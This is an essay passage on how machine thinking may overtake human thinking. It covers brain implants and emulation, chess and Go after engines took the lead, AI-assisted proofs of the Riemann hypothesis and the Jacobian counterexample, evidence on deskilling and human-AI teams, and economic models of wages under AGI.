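An implant could also send information into the brain. At 10 bits a second, a person who never slept would take in only about 4 gigabytes in a hundred years, so writing knowledge in directly would be an enormous gain. Bostrom thinks that copying it from another brain is infeasible because each brain stores concepts in its own way. Hinton can't use someone else's connection strengths for the same reason. Jiang argues similarly that a pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's hands, muscles and years of practice, so it wouldn't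 work in somebody else's body. Stimulation might help a student learn a physical skill faster, but she would still have to practice. Jiang doesn't settle whether facts alone could be uploaded.

Musk's remark about phones suggests a more modest kind of merging, in which a person makes a few choices and a computer does the rest. Ten bits a second is enough for that, because a short instruction like "Book the cheapest flight" can set off hours of machine work. But people can already give such instructions by talking, and nearly all the added thinking happens on chips.

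### Copying a brain into software

Whole brain emulation means reproducing a particular brain in software closely enough that the software thinks as the brain does. Technicians would first preserve the brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software would then trace every neuron and synapse across the images. From these traces, researchers would build a model with equations for when each neuron fires and a strength for each connection. Finally, a computer would run the model and connect it to a real or simulated body to give it sensory input.

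Scanning has advanced the most. In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire project published one for an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain, published by the MICrONS project in 2025, covers one cubic millimeter, about a five-hundredth of the whole. It contains some 500 million synapses, and its images take up 1.6 petabytes. A human brain is over a million times larger than that sample, so scanning one this way would produce roughly 2 million petabytes.

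Wiring alone doesn't show how a brain behaves. For decades after the worm's map appeared, nobody could turn it into a simulation that did everything the worm does, partly because the map doesn't show how strong each connection is or how chemical signals change it. Simulating the fly has been more successful. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues ran a simple model of its whole brain. When they activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons make the fly feed. It is still far from reproducing everything a particular fly does.

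Researchers need recordings of brain activity to check whether a model fires as the real brain does, so the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, reviews these recordings as well as wiring maps and models. Researchers have recorded about a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons at once, but only about twice a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes. A person has 86 billion neurons, and no microscope can reach most of them while that person is alive.

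Running an emulation could take far more computing power than matching a brain's abilities, because the software has to reproduce how one particular brain works. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 emulation roadmap estimated that this would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a fairly simple model of spiking neurons and 10²² for one with detailed electrical activity. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could run about 20,000 emulations at the lower estimate, or two at the higher one.

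### Hanson's emulated workers

The economist Robin Hanson gives the fullest picture of a world with cheap emulations in *The Age of Em* (2016), which uses standard economics to work out how these "ems" would live. Employers would copy the most productive people, so most ems would descend from perhaps a few hundred humans. A typical em would think about 1,000 times as fast as a person and live in virtual reality, running on computers packed into one of a few dense, hot cities. Because anyone could make another copy of a good worker, competition would push em wages down to roughly the cost of the hardware.

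Many ems would exist only briefly. An em lawyer could copy herself, have the copy spend what felt like several hours reading a contract, and then end it or retire it to a slower computer. Hanson expects the economy to double every month or so. The age of ems might last only a year or two by the calendar, though a fast em would experience a thousand years or more. Biological humans would live outside the cities and rely mostly on investment income.

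Unlike implant users, ems could keep up with AI. At 1,000 times human speed, an em would make choices at about 10,000 bits a second, more than three times the rate of the AI model above. But Hanson assumed that emulation would arrive before software that could do most human jobs, and that now looks wrong. Companies can already rent AI that does a growing share of office work, so they have little reason to wait for ems. AI might speed up brain mapping enough to make emulation possible, but ems would then enter an economy that already had AI workers, which would be cheaper and which designers could modify much more freely than a copied brain.

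### What would still be human

Genetic enhancement would keep thinking both biological and human, at least for modest gains, but it would do little to raise the biological share. Even doubling everyone's useful thinking would delay parity with digital thinking by only about eight months if digital thinking tripled each year, or 20 months if it grew 1.5-fold. Hsu's largest gains could matter far more, but someone with a thousand altered genes and no intellectual equal among today's people might seem less human to us than a chatbot trained on our books.

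A person with a brain implant is still human and still has a biological brain, but the extra thinking is digital. Someone who hands 99% of a job to a computer through an electrode does only 1% of it, just as they would if they had typed the request.

With emulation, nearly all thinking could be digital and still come from minds that remember a human childhood. If a trillion ems ran at ordinary human speed, the 8.2 billion living brains would do about 0.8% of the thinking, which would fulfill Musk's forecast. Whether the ems would be conscious is as uncertain as it is for any other digital mind. If Hanson is right about whom employers would copy, almost nobody alive today would be copied.

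## What happened to human thinking where machines took the lead

Machines have been better than people at chess for about twenty years and at Go for about ten, and in 2026 they took the lead in parts of mathematics. People still play both games, and Go professionals have improved, but a person can no longer help the best chess engine choose a move. Mathematicians now have proofs that they know are correct but don't yet understand.

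### Chess

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. A year later Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each man could consult a computer. Players came to call such human-computer teams centaurs. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament admitted any mix of people and machines. The winners were two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who played as a team and ran several engines. doc.surf's *advanced chess* describes the winner as a single amateur who was an expert in chess software, and says many had expected the grandmasters to win. Kasparov concluded that ordinary players who used their computers well could beat a strong computer playing alone, and even grandmasters who used theirs badly.

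The main job of the person in a centaur was to decide which program to follow when the programs gave conflicting advice, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). The person didn't usually contribute better chess judgment. Suppose one engine recommends taking a pawn and another recommends defending the king. Someone who knows that the first engine underrates slow attacks can side with the second, and the team then plays better than either engine would alone. There was time for such comparisons because freestyle games gave each side 60 to 90 minutes plus a few seconds a move, according to *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*.

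The advantage faded as engines improved, because a person who overruled one was increasingly likely to be wrong. Choosing between engines later became useful again, when self-taught programs such as AlphaZero turned out to play quite differently from traditional ones such as Stockfish. But Marginal Revolution reports that a program now makes that choice too.

Human-engine teams lasted longest in correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use engines. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* dates the end of meaningful contests between the best human and an engine to 2005, but describes people still researching openings with engines well after that. Nearly all top-level correspondence games now end in draws, so even good opening research seldom changes a result.

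Engines also changed games between people. All 12 slow games in the 2018 world championship match were draws, after more than 50 hours of play. TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* describes how Magnus Carlsen, who won that match on tiebreaks, later gave up his title and shifted toward faster games, in which people make more mistakes. He also promotes a version of chess, called freestyle, that shuffles the starting position. There are 960 possible starting positions, so memorizing an engine's best replies to one of them rarely helps.

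These changes protect what people enjoy about chess, which is a contest between two players who have to find the moves themselves. Chess.com passed 200 million registered members in 2025, although a free phone program could beat any of them. Chess shows that people will keep thinking hard about something after machines have surpassed them, but it has an audience that will pay to watch people struggle to find a move. Few people would pay to watch that kind of struggle in work such as accounting.

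### Go

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Lee retired three years later and said that AI was an entity that could not be defeated. Other professionals began studying with AI programs, and their play improved.

To measure the change, Shin, Kim and colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 (*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, 2023). For each move, they used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the move the program would have chosen, which required simulating 58 billion positions from games that never took place. The smaller the gap between the two estimates, the better the decision. They measured novelty by how early each game reached a move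 that nobody had played in that situation before.

The quality of professional Go players' decisions stayed roughly level for 66 years, then began to climb after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017, Scientific American reported. Players also started making new moves earlier in games. Before AlphaGo, new moves were on average worse than familiar ones, but afterward they became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues say only that AI "may have" caused these changes by prompting players to abandon traditional strategies, because they had no comparison group of professionals without access to AI.

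Part of the gain could be memorization. If a player memorizes the openings a program rates highest, the program will rate those moves highly whether or not the player knows why they work. University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes a later analysis of nearly 750,000 moves, in which professionals made better decisions when they followed strategies that AI suggested. Sukwoong Choi and his co-authors found the largest gains in the opening, where memory helps most. But players also made fewer and smaller errors, and every long game eventually reaches a position that nobody has studied.

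Whatever the mix, people still had a lot of room to improve after 66 years of professional study. They improved within a few years of having stronger programs to learn from, though they are still far weaker than the programs.

A person can still beat a strong Go program by exploiting a blind spot. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a program that ranked above the best humans. He slowly surrounded one of its groups of stones while playing elsewhere on the board to draw its moves away, a trap most human players would notice. Pelrine learned the trick from the games of another program, which researchers had trained to look for ways to beat the first one.

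### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. A standard formula, written li(x), estimates how many primes there are up to any number x. Up to a trillion, there are 37,607,912,018 primes, and the formula is off by only 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x above about 2,700 the error is less than

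√x × ln x / (8π)

When x is a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million. Computers have long been able to check individual cases like this one, but only a proof could cover every x.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released such a proof on 20 November 2026. He had found it in about six weeks with Claude, the company's AI. He guided Claude toward combining two ideas that had worked together in a simpler problem. Claude then supplied much of the technical argument, some of it in areas where Alpöge says he has little expertise. The Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". As a student, he had planned to wait decades before taking on the problem, so that he could first learn the tools it might need.

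Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, instead of an ordinary paper. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. Alpöge also mentioned a written version of over 250,000 pages, but later said he had meant the number as a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

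Lean's core is a small program, the kernel, that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. The code could still prove a slightly different statement from the Riemann hypothesis, add an extra assumption, or exploit a bug in the kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, explains how volunteers ruled these out. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several separately written kernels then checked every step, using an exported copy of the proof that could not run hidden code.

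Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, describes his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, nanoda, checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems without finding an error. Checking the entire proof on another computer took less than 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

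A proof checker can catch an AI model's errors because the two work differently. The model is statistical and can make plausible mistakes, while the checker follows exact rules, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Programmers have also written versions of the checker's kernel in different languages, which are unlikely to share a bug. A proof that passes all these checks is more certain to be free of errors than most long proofs in mathematics journals, which may have had only a few human readers.

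Five days later Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, and several colleagues used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. They also released a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reported that outside programmers had tried automatically deleting unused code from the original, but could remove only about 8%. Sernau and Claude replaced some parts with new arguments. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud computer, while the short version takes an hour or two on an ordinary one. Rubinstein confirmed that the short version proves the same theorems. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, and the people mainly gave directions and suggestions. No mathematician had read the short version from beginning to end when Sernau released it.

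### Knowing that a result is true and understanding why

Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that mathematicians who read a proof line by line normally gain a deep understanding of why the result is true. A computer checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so mathematicians can be sure of the result without reading the proof that way. Kontorovich said he does not yet understand it.

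For some purposes, knowing that the result is true is enough. Mathematicians have spent generations proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". The proof established the conclusions of all these theorems at once, and even people who can't follow it can rely on them.

Understanding matters more for finding new results. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that people value the problem partly because solving it should require a new kind of mathematics, or a new link between distant areas. Nobody can use that link elsewhere without knowing what it is. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof, with help from three AI systems, but it relies on 13 statements that it doesn't prove. Other guides run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that these were also written largely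 with AI, and that no independent person had fully reviewed them by 1 December.

Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft of another proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They are still working through it. If it is right, it may be easier to learn from than Claude's proof. But in late November, mathematicians were sure that Claude's proof was correct, even though nobody had read it, and were not yet sure of Masullo's.

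A smaller discovery gives an idea of what catching up involves. A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, nearby points always go to different places. The Jacobian conjecture was that distant points must then go to different places too, so that the map could always be reversed.

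In July 2026 Claude Fable found a map of three numbers that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone good at high-school algebra can check this by hand. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge announced the map and credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

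The check doesn't explain why such a map exists. For a map of this complexity, up to 1,329 coefficients in the determinant have to cancel, and the map has only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao (2026) writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that this looks like a "massive miracle". A day after the announcement, he set out on his blog, What's new, to explain it with as few miracles as possible, building on a geometric explanation others had already found.

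Tao starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. Three different pairs give the cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because any of its three factors could be the linear one, so the cubic alone doesn't show which pair produced it. But if the factors change slightly, the roots move only slightly, and it is still clear which root came from the linear factor. Multiplication can therefore be reversed for small changes but not overall, as the counterexample requires.

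But the pairs of factors involve five numbers, and the counterexample involves only three. Tao adds two conditions that leave a three-dimensional set of pairs. With the right choice of conditions, this set has the same shape as ordinary three-dimensional space, so the multiplication becomes a map of the kind the conjecture describes. He proves this by calculation but says he has no completely satisfying geometric reason for it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, take a different approach, which explains which terms appear in the formula but not the numbers in front of them.

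Tao's explanation reduces hundreds of apparent coincidences to one step that still looks surprising. It also suggests what to try next, such as multiplying polynomials of other degrees, while the formula alone suggests very little. He used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and check some of his calculations, so AI helped with the understanding as well as the discovery.

But mathematics can also move forward before people understand the previous result. Nine days after Alpöge's release, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended his method to a wider family of functions, though the extension relies on three assumptions that others still have to match to published theorems. If AI systems can simplify and extend one another's proofs, mathematics may no longer need human understanding to progress. People might still want that understanding for its own sake, or to decide which questions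 are worth asking.

### How mathematicians have responded

An expert like Tao took a day to digest a three-line formula. In October 2026 OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, a release mathematicians call "The Drop". If each result took a week to digest, one expert would need more than 13 years to get through them all.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 because, its committee says, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but they can submit at most five papers each, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so a bad explanation could damage a reputation. By November the public list had 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as usual. A video is a reasonable test for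 now, but answers to unscripted questions would be harder to fake, since a fluent speaker could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote.

Many young mathematicians doubt that they have a future in the field. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. Nearly all the respondents answered before The Drop, and the survey came out before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Worried people may have been more likely to respond, and some who said they might leave may stay. But explaining AI's proofs will take people with years of training, so if enough young mathematicians leave, the field could lose its ability to understand those proofs even if today's mathematicians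 keep all their skills.

### Whether using AI makes people less skilled

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). They randomly assigned classes to practice mathematics with their usual books and notes, with a chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT, or with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practiced and then took an exam without any help.

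| Group | Practice score compared with books and notes | Exam score compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often asked for the answer, and they didn't realize they had learned less. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and got about half of the problems wrong, so some pupils may have practiced its mistakes. A current model would make far fewer errors, but that would also make copying more tempting. The exam came right after practice on the same topic, so the experiment shows that pupils learned less than they could have, but it can't show that AI takes away a skill someone already has.

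The clearest study of experienced workers comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four centers that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

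A drop of six percentage points would be serious, since a missed adenoma can become a cancer. The doctors may have come to rely on the software to catch what they missed. But the study compared different patients at different times, and the centers did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved before it was introduced. AI normally raises detection, so either the doctors had become less careful in every examination or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The study is a good reason to run a randomized trial, but it doesn't establish how much skill the doctors lost, or whether a few weeks without AI would have restored it.

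Randomized experiments published in 2026 also found losses. Shen and Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about the library afterward, compared with 67% for those who wrote the code themselves. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance. Within that group, those who asked the AI to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who let it write everything. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious about the library.

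In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Grace Liu and colleagues describe a series of experiments with 1,222 people. Some solved problems in areas such as mathematics and reading with an AI, which the researchers then took away. After about ten minutes of help, they did worse on their own than people who had never had any, and gave up more often. Ten minutes is too short to forget a skill, so the most likely explanation is a change in effort or motivation. That change could be a temporary reaction to losing the AI, but it would matter more if years of AI use made giving up a habit.

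Other experiments found that AI can improve learning. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues taught 194 Harvard physics students one topic in class and another at home with an AI tutor. Half the students used the tutor for the first topic, and the other half used it for the second. The typical student learned more than twice as much with the tutor and spent 49 minutes on the lesson instead of 60. In class, students spent much of the time solving problems together rather than listening to a lecture. But the researchers had given the tutor worked solutions and told it to go one step at a time, and they tested students soon after the lesson.

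Whether AI helps or harms learning seems to depend mostly on who does the difficult part. The Turkish tutor and the Harvard tutor made students work through each step, while the ordinary chatbot let them skip steps. Go professionals have a strong reason to do the difficult part themselves because they train with AI but compete without it, whereas few office workers are ever tested on what they can do alone.

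None of these experiments followed people long enough to show a lasting loss of skill. A better trial would give AI to half of the experienced workers in it for a year, then take it away and test everyone. It would test them all again after a month of unaided practice. If the gap between the two halves closed within that month, the workers who had used AI had only been out of practice. Pilots already train regularly in simulators for emergencies that the autopilot can't handle, and doctors could do something similar.

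### When a person still improves the result

Even a highly skilled person may not improve on what a machine would do alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. If the better partner's scores follow a bell curve, a typical combination would rank at about their 41st percentile.

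How well people and AI performed together depended heavily on which was stronger. In one experiment on recognizing birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. People who are good at a task tend to know when to trust the AI, while those who are bad at it often overrule the AI when it is right.

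A simple formula shows why the person's job gets harder as AI improves. Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The accuracy of the two together is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

This is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if

c / s > a / (1 − a)

Suppose a reviewer catches half of an AI's mistakes. If the AI is right 73% of the time, the reviewer can spoil up to 18% of its correct answers before doing more harm than good. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the limit is about 0.5%. Centaur chess ended for roughly this reason. Engine mistakes became so rare that nearly every time a person disagreed with the engine, the person was wrong, even though people hadn't become worse at spotting mistakes.

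The experiments in the analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most people had used a chatbot, and most involved choosing between a few options. Results were better for tasks where people created something, such as text or images, but far fewer experiments covered those tasks. Current models can also explain their reasoning, although a persuasive explanation can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong answer.

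Later research has found another way for combinations of people and AI to fail. In a study of nearly 1,300 people in the UK, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave each person a description of a medical problem and asked what might be wrong. Given the full description, AI models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or whatever else they normally would at home. Those using the models often left out important symptoms or missed the right answer when the model suggested it. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting missing details from users.

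Dividing work between people and AI can work better than having a person review everything. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, an AI system rated each scan for risk. Two radiologists then read each high-risk scan and one read each of the others, whereas in ordinary screening two read every scan. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the ordinary group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Results published in 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common in the AI group. But no group had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists improved on what the AI would have achieved without them.

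Some people call the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "centaur science", according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Alpöge contributed the starting ideas and chose the approach, and Mathew prompted the question that led to the Jacobian counterexample. Early centaurs in chess did similar work, choosing which engine to trust until a program could choose better. Programs could learn to do this because the result of every chess game shows whether the choice was good. Mathematicians may need years to find out whether a question was worth asking, so AI has much less to learn from, and people may keep the job of choosing questions for longer.

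## What human work would earn

If machines did every job better than people, people could still earn a living, but only if having a machine do the same work cost enough. The best-known economic model of such a world predicts that wages would hold up while workers' share of total income shrank toward zero. Both predictions depend on assumptions that other economists dispute.

### Why a worse worker can still find work

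In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith imagines a machine that can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Suppose the human doctor would produce only $50 as an engineer.

| Value produced per hour | Medicine | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | $1,000 | $2,000 |
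| Person | $200 | $50 |

If there is only one machine, it should do the engineering while she sees patients. Together they would produce $2,200 an hour, compared with $1,050 if they swapped jobs. Economists say she has a comparative advantage in medicine, because the machine is only five times as good as she is at medicine but 40 times as good at engineering. She can earn up to $200 an hour because moving the machine to medicine would lose $2,000 an hour of engineering.

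Now suppose companies build enough machines for all the engineering worth doing, and the rent for a machine falls. A machine does five times as much doctoring in an hour as she does, so patients will pay her at most a fifth of its rent. If the rent falls from $500 an hour to $5, the most she can earn falls from $100 an hour to $1. Medicine is still her comparative advantage, since engineering would pay even less. The principle shows which job she should do but sets no minimum for her pay.

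Smith doubts that the rent would fall this far. He argues that as AI makes society richer, people will want more of what AI can do, and demand for its best uses will raise the price of computing power. This is a good argument while chips are hard to make, and he points out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. But if companies can eventually build as many machines as they like, competition should push the rent down toward the cost of making and powering one.

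### Restrepo's ceiling on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen in the long run. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic, assumes that the world develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all valuable work with computers. The amount of any task that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

Here L is the human work on the task, Q is the computing power used on it, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work.

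Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without either more of it or an endless rise in its price. Producing energy, feeding people and advancing science are likely examples. He calls other work supplementary. This might include crafts, hospitality and customer support, and he suggests that academic economics may belong there.

Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work. Suppose that AI designed houses and only people built them. As computing power grew, designs would pile up and builders' pay would rise until it was worth having machines build as well. From then on, an extra builder is worth only the computing power she saves:

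wage = A × c

The most a worker can earn is the value that one more unit of computing power adds to output, multiplied by the number of units needed to replicate her most demanding work. If she asked for more, her employer would use a machine. People who do the supplementary work that machines leave to them earn less than this ceiling, because at a higher wage it would pay to automate their work too.

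If H is the computing power needed to replicate everyone's work, and Q is now all the computing power in the economy, workers' share of income is at most H / (Q + H). Suppose H is 100 units and each unit adds $1 of output. If Q is also 100 units, workers earn $100 out of $200, or half. If Q is 9,900 units, they still earn $100, but out of $10,000, or 1%. The formula for the biological share of intelligence is the same. If replicating a person's work takes as much computing power as matching a brain, Musk's 1% forecast implies, in Restrepo's model, that workers would get at most 1% of income.

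Today's chip prices suggest how low the ceiling on wages could be. An H100-equivalent chip, which performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, costs $17,000, or about 49 cents an hour over four years of constant use. Electricity adds about 9 cents an hour. If one such chip could replicate a person's work, the ceiling would be about 60 cents an hour, plus the cost of buildings and other equipment. If the work took 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the ceiling would be about $60 an hour, plus those same costs. No software can yet do everything a worker does at these prices, and a rush to buy chips would raise chip prices.

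If all workers earned 60 cents an hour, they wouldn't necessarily be poor, because most goods and services would also become far cheaper. Restrepo shows that total wages would buy at least as much as before AGI. Otherwise, he argues, workers could set up a zone without AI, make things the old way and earn their old wages.

### When wages could fall anyway

That guarantee holds only if markets are competitive, so that people earn what they add to output, and if only computing power and human skill are scarce. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and data center owners would bid for both. Smith notes that horses were still good at pulling things after cars arrived, but people had more profitable uses for the city land occupied by stables.

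Matthew Barnett develops this objection in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, using a standard formula for output. With illustrative numbers, it is

output = L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1

where L is labor, K is equipment and W is land. AI workers add to L. If labor grows a thousandfold and nothing else does, wages fall by 94%. If equipment also grows a thousandfold, wages fall by only half, because the amount of land hasn't changed. Better technology could more than make up for this, but Barnett expects progress to slow as it nears physical limits. He guesses that there is a one in three chance of wages falling below what a person needs to survive by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125.

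Restrepo replies that even if land stays scarce, the combined total of wages and income from land would rise. But a tenant who owns no land could still be worse off. Barnett's argument is convincing for the distant future, but his estimate for 2045 depends on AI workers multiplying much faster than they can improve technology and build equipment.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over ever more complex ones. If human tasks can be endlessly complex, and enough of them are very complex, people always have work to move to and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, wages collapse once machines reach it. Wages can also fall earlier if automation pushes people into the remaining jobs faster than companies can build equipment for them to use.

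AI's results in mathematics make it harder to believe that difficult thinking will always provide enough human work. Physical work might be safer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if machines can never do some essential physical task, workers can keep a fixed share of income, even if computing power grows without limit. If that share is 30%, a thousandfold increase in cognitive work would multiply both output and wages by about 126.

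However, the task has to be impossible to automate, not just difficult. If robots learned it after 30 years, wages could climb for 30 years and then drop suddenly. Restrepo predicts such drops if software holds automation back, because companies can replace workers as soon as a program is good enough. If computing power is the constraint, he expects a more gradual change.

### Work that people want a person to do

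In the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discuss a "relational sector" that might stay scarce. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives entertainment, professional sports and companionship as examples. If people always spent a tenth of their income on human work of this kind, workers would keep at least a tenth of all income, and their pay would grow with the economy.

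Restrepo doubts that the human touch is priceless. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a much better AI doctor because it wasn't human. They probably wouldn't, because they want the child to get well. But his argument is much weaker where the person is part of what the customer is buying, as in sports, where fans want to see what people can do.

A bigger concern is that there may be too few such jobs. People still keep horses for fun, but far fewer than they once kept for transport. A few singers could satisfy an enormous audience. If millions of former office workers competed to be companions, the pay for that work could fall.

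*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that people will also have to set goals for AI, check its work and take legal responsibility for it. If one person could check the work of thousands of machines, these tasks would not support many jobs.

Governments could also reserve some jobs for people. A law that only a person may prescribe drugs would protect doctors' pay, but patients would bear the cost and workers in other fields would gain nothing. Smith favors limits on the land and energy that data centers use. These would keep AI scarcer in every occupation and leave more land and energy for people. But everyone would get less of what AI can produce.

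### What the data show so far

The American job market in late 2026 is weak in places, but machines are not replacing workers throughout the economy. Unemployment fell to 4% in November even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). It fell partly because 178,000 people left the workforce. Hourly wages were 3% higher than a year earlier, the smallest rise in almost six years.

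The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts workers' share of American business output outside farming at 53.0% in the third quarter, close to its lowest level since records began in 1947. The share was 66.2% in late 1960, and most of the decline came before chatbots. It has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, as Phillips (2026) shows in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Weaker unions and the movement of factories abroad help explain the long decline, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026).

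IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.6 million people a month for all reasons. The count leaves out companies that stopped hiring, but it may include layoffs that had little to do with AI. According to Lichtenberg, Altman said in March that almost every company that lays people off blames AI, "whether or not it really is about AI".

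The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. It found that 11% of companies using AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12% of those not using it. Of the companies using AI, 39% had added staff, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026). Growing companies may be more likely to adopt AI, so these figures don't show that AI creates jobs.

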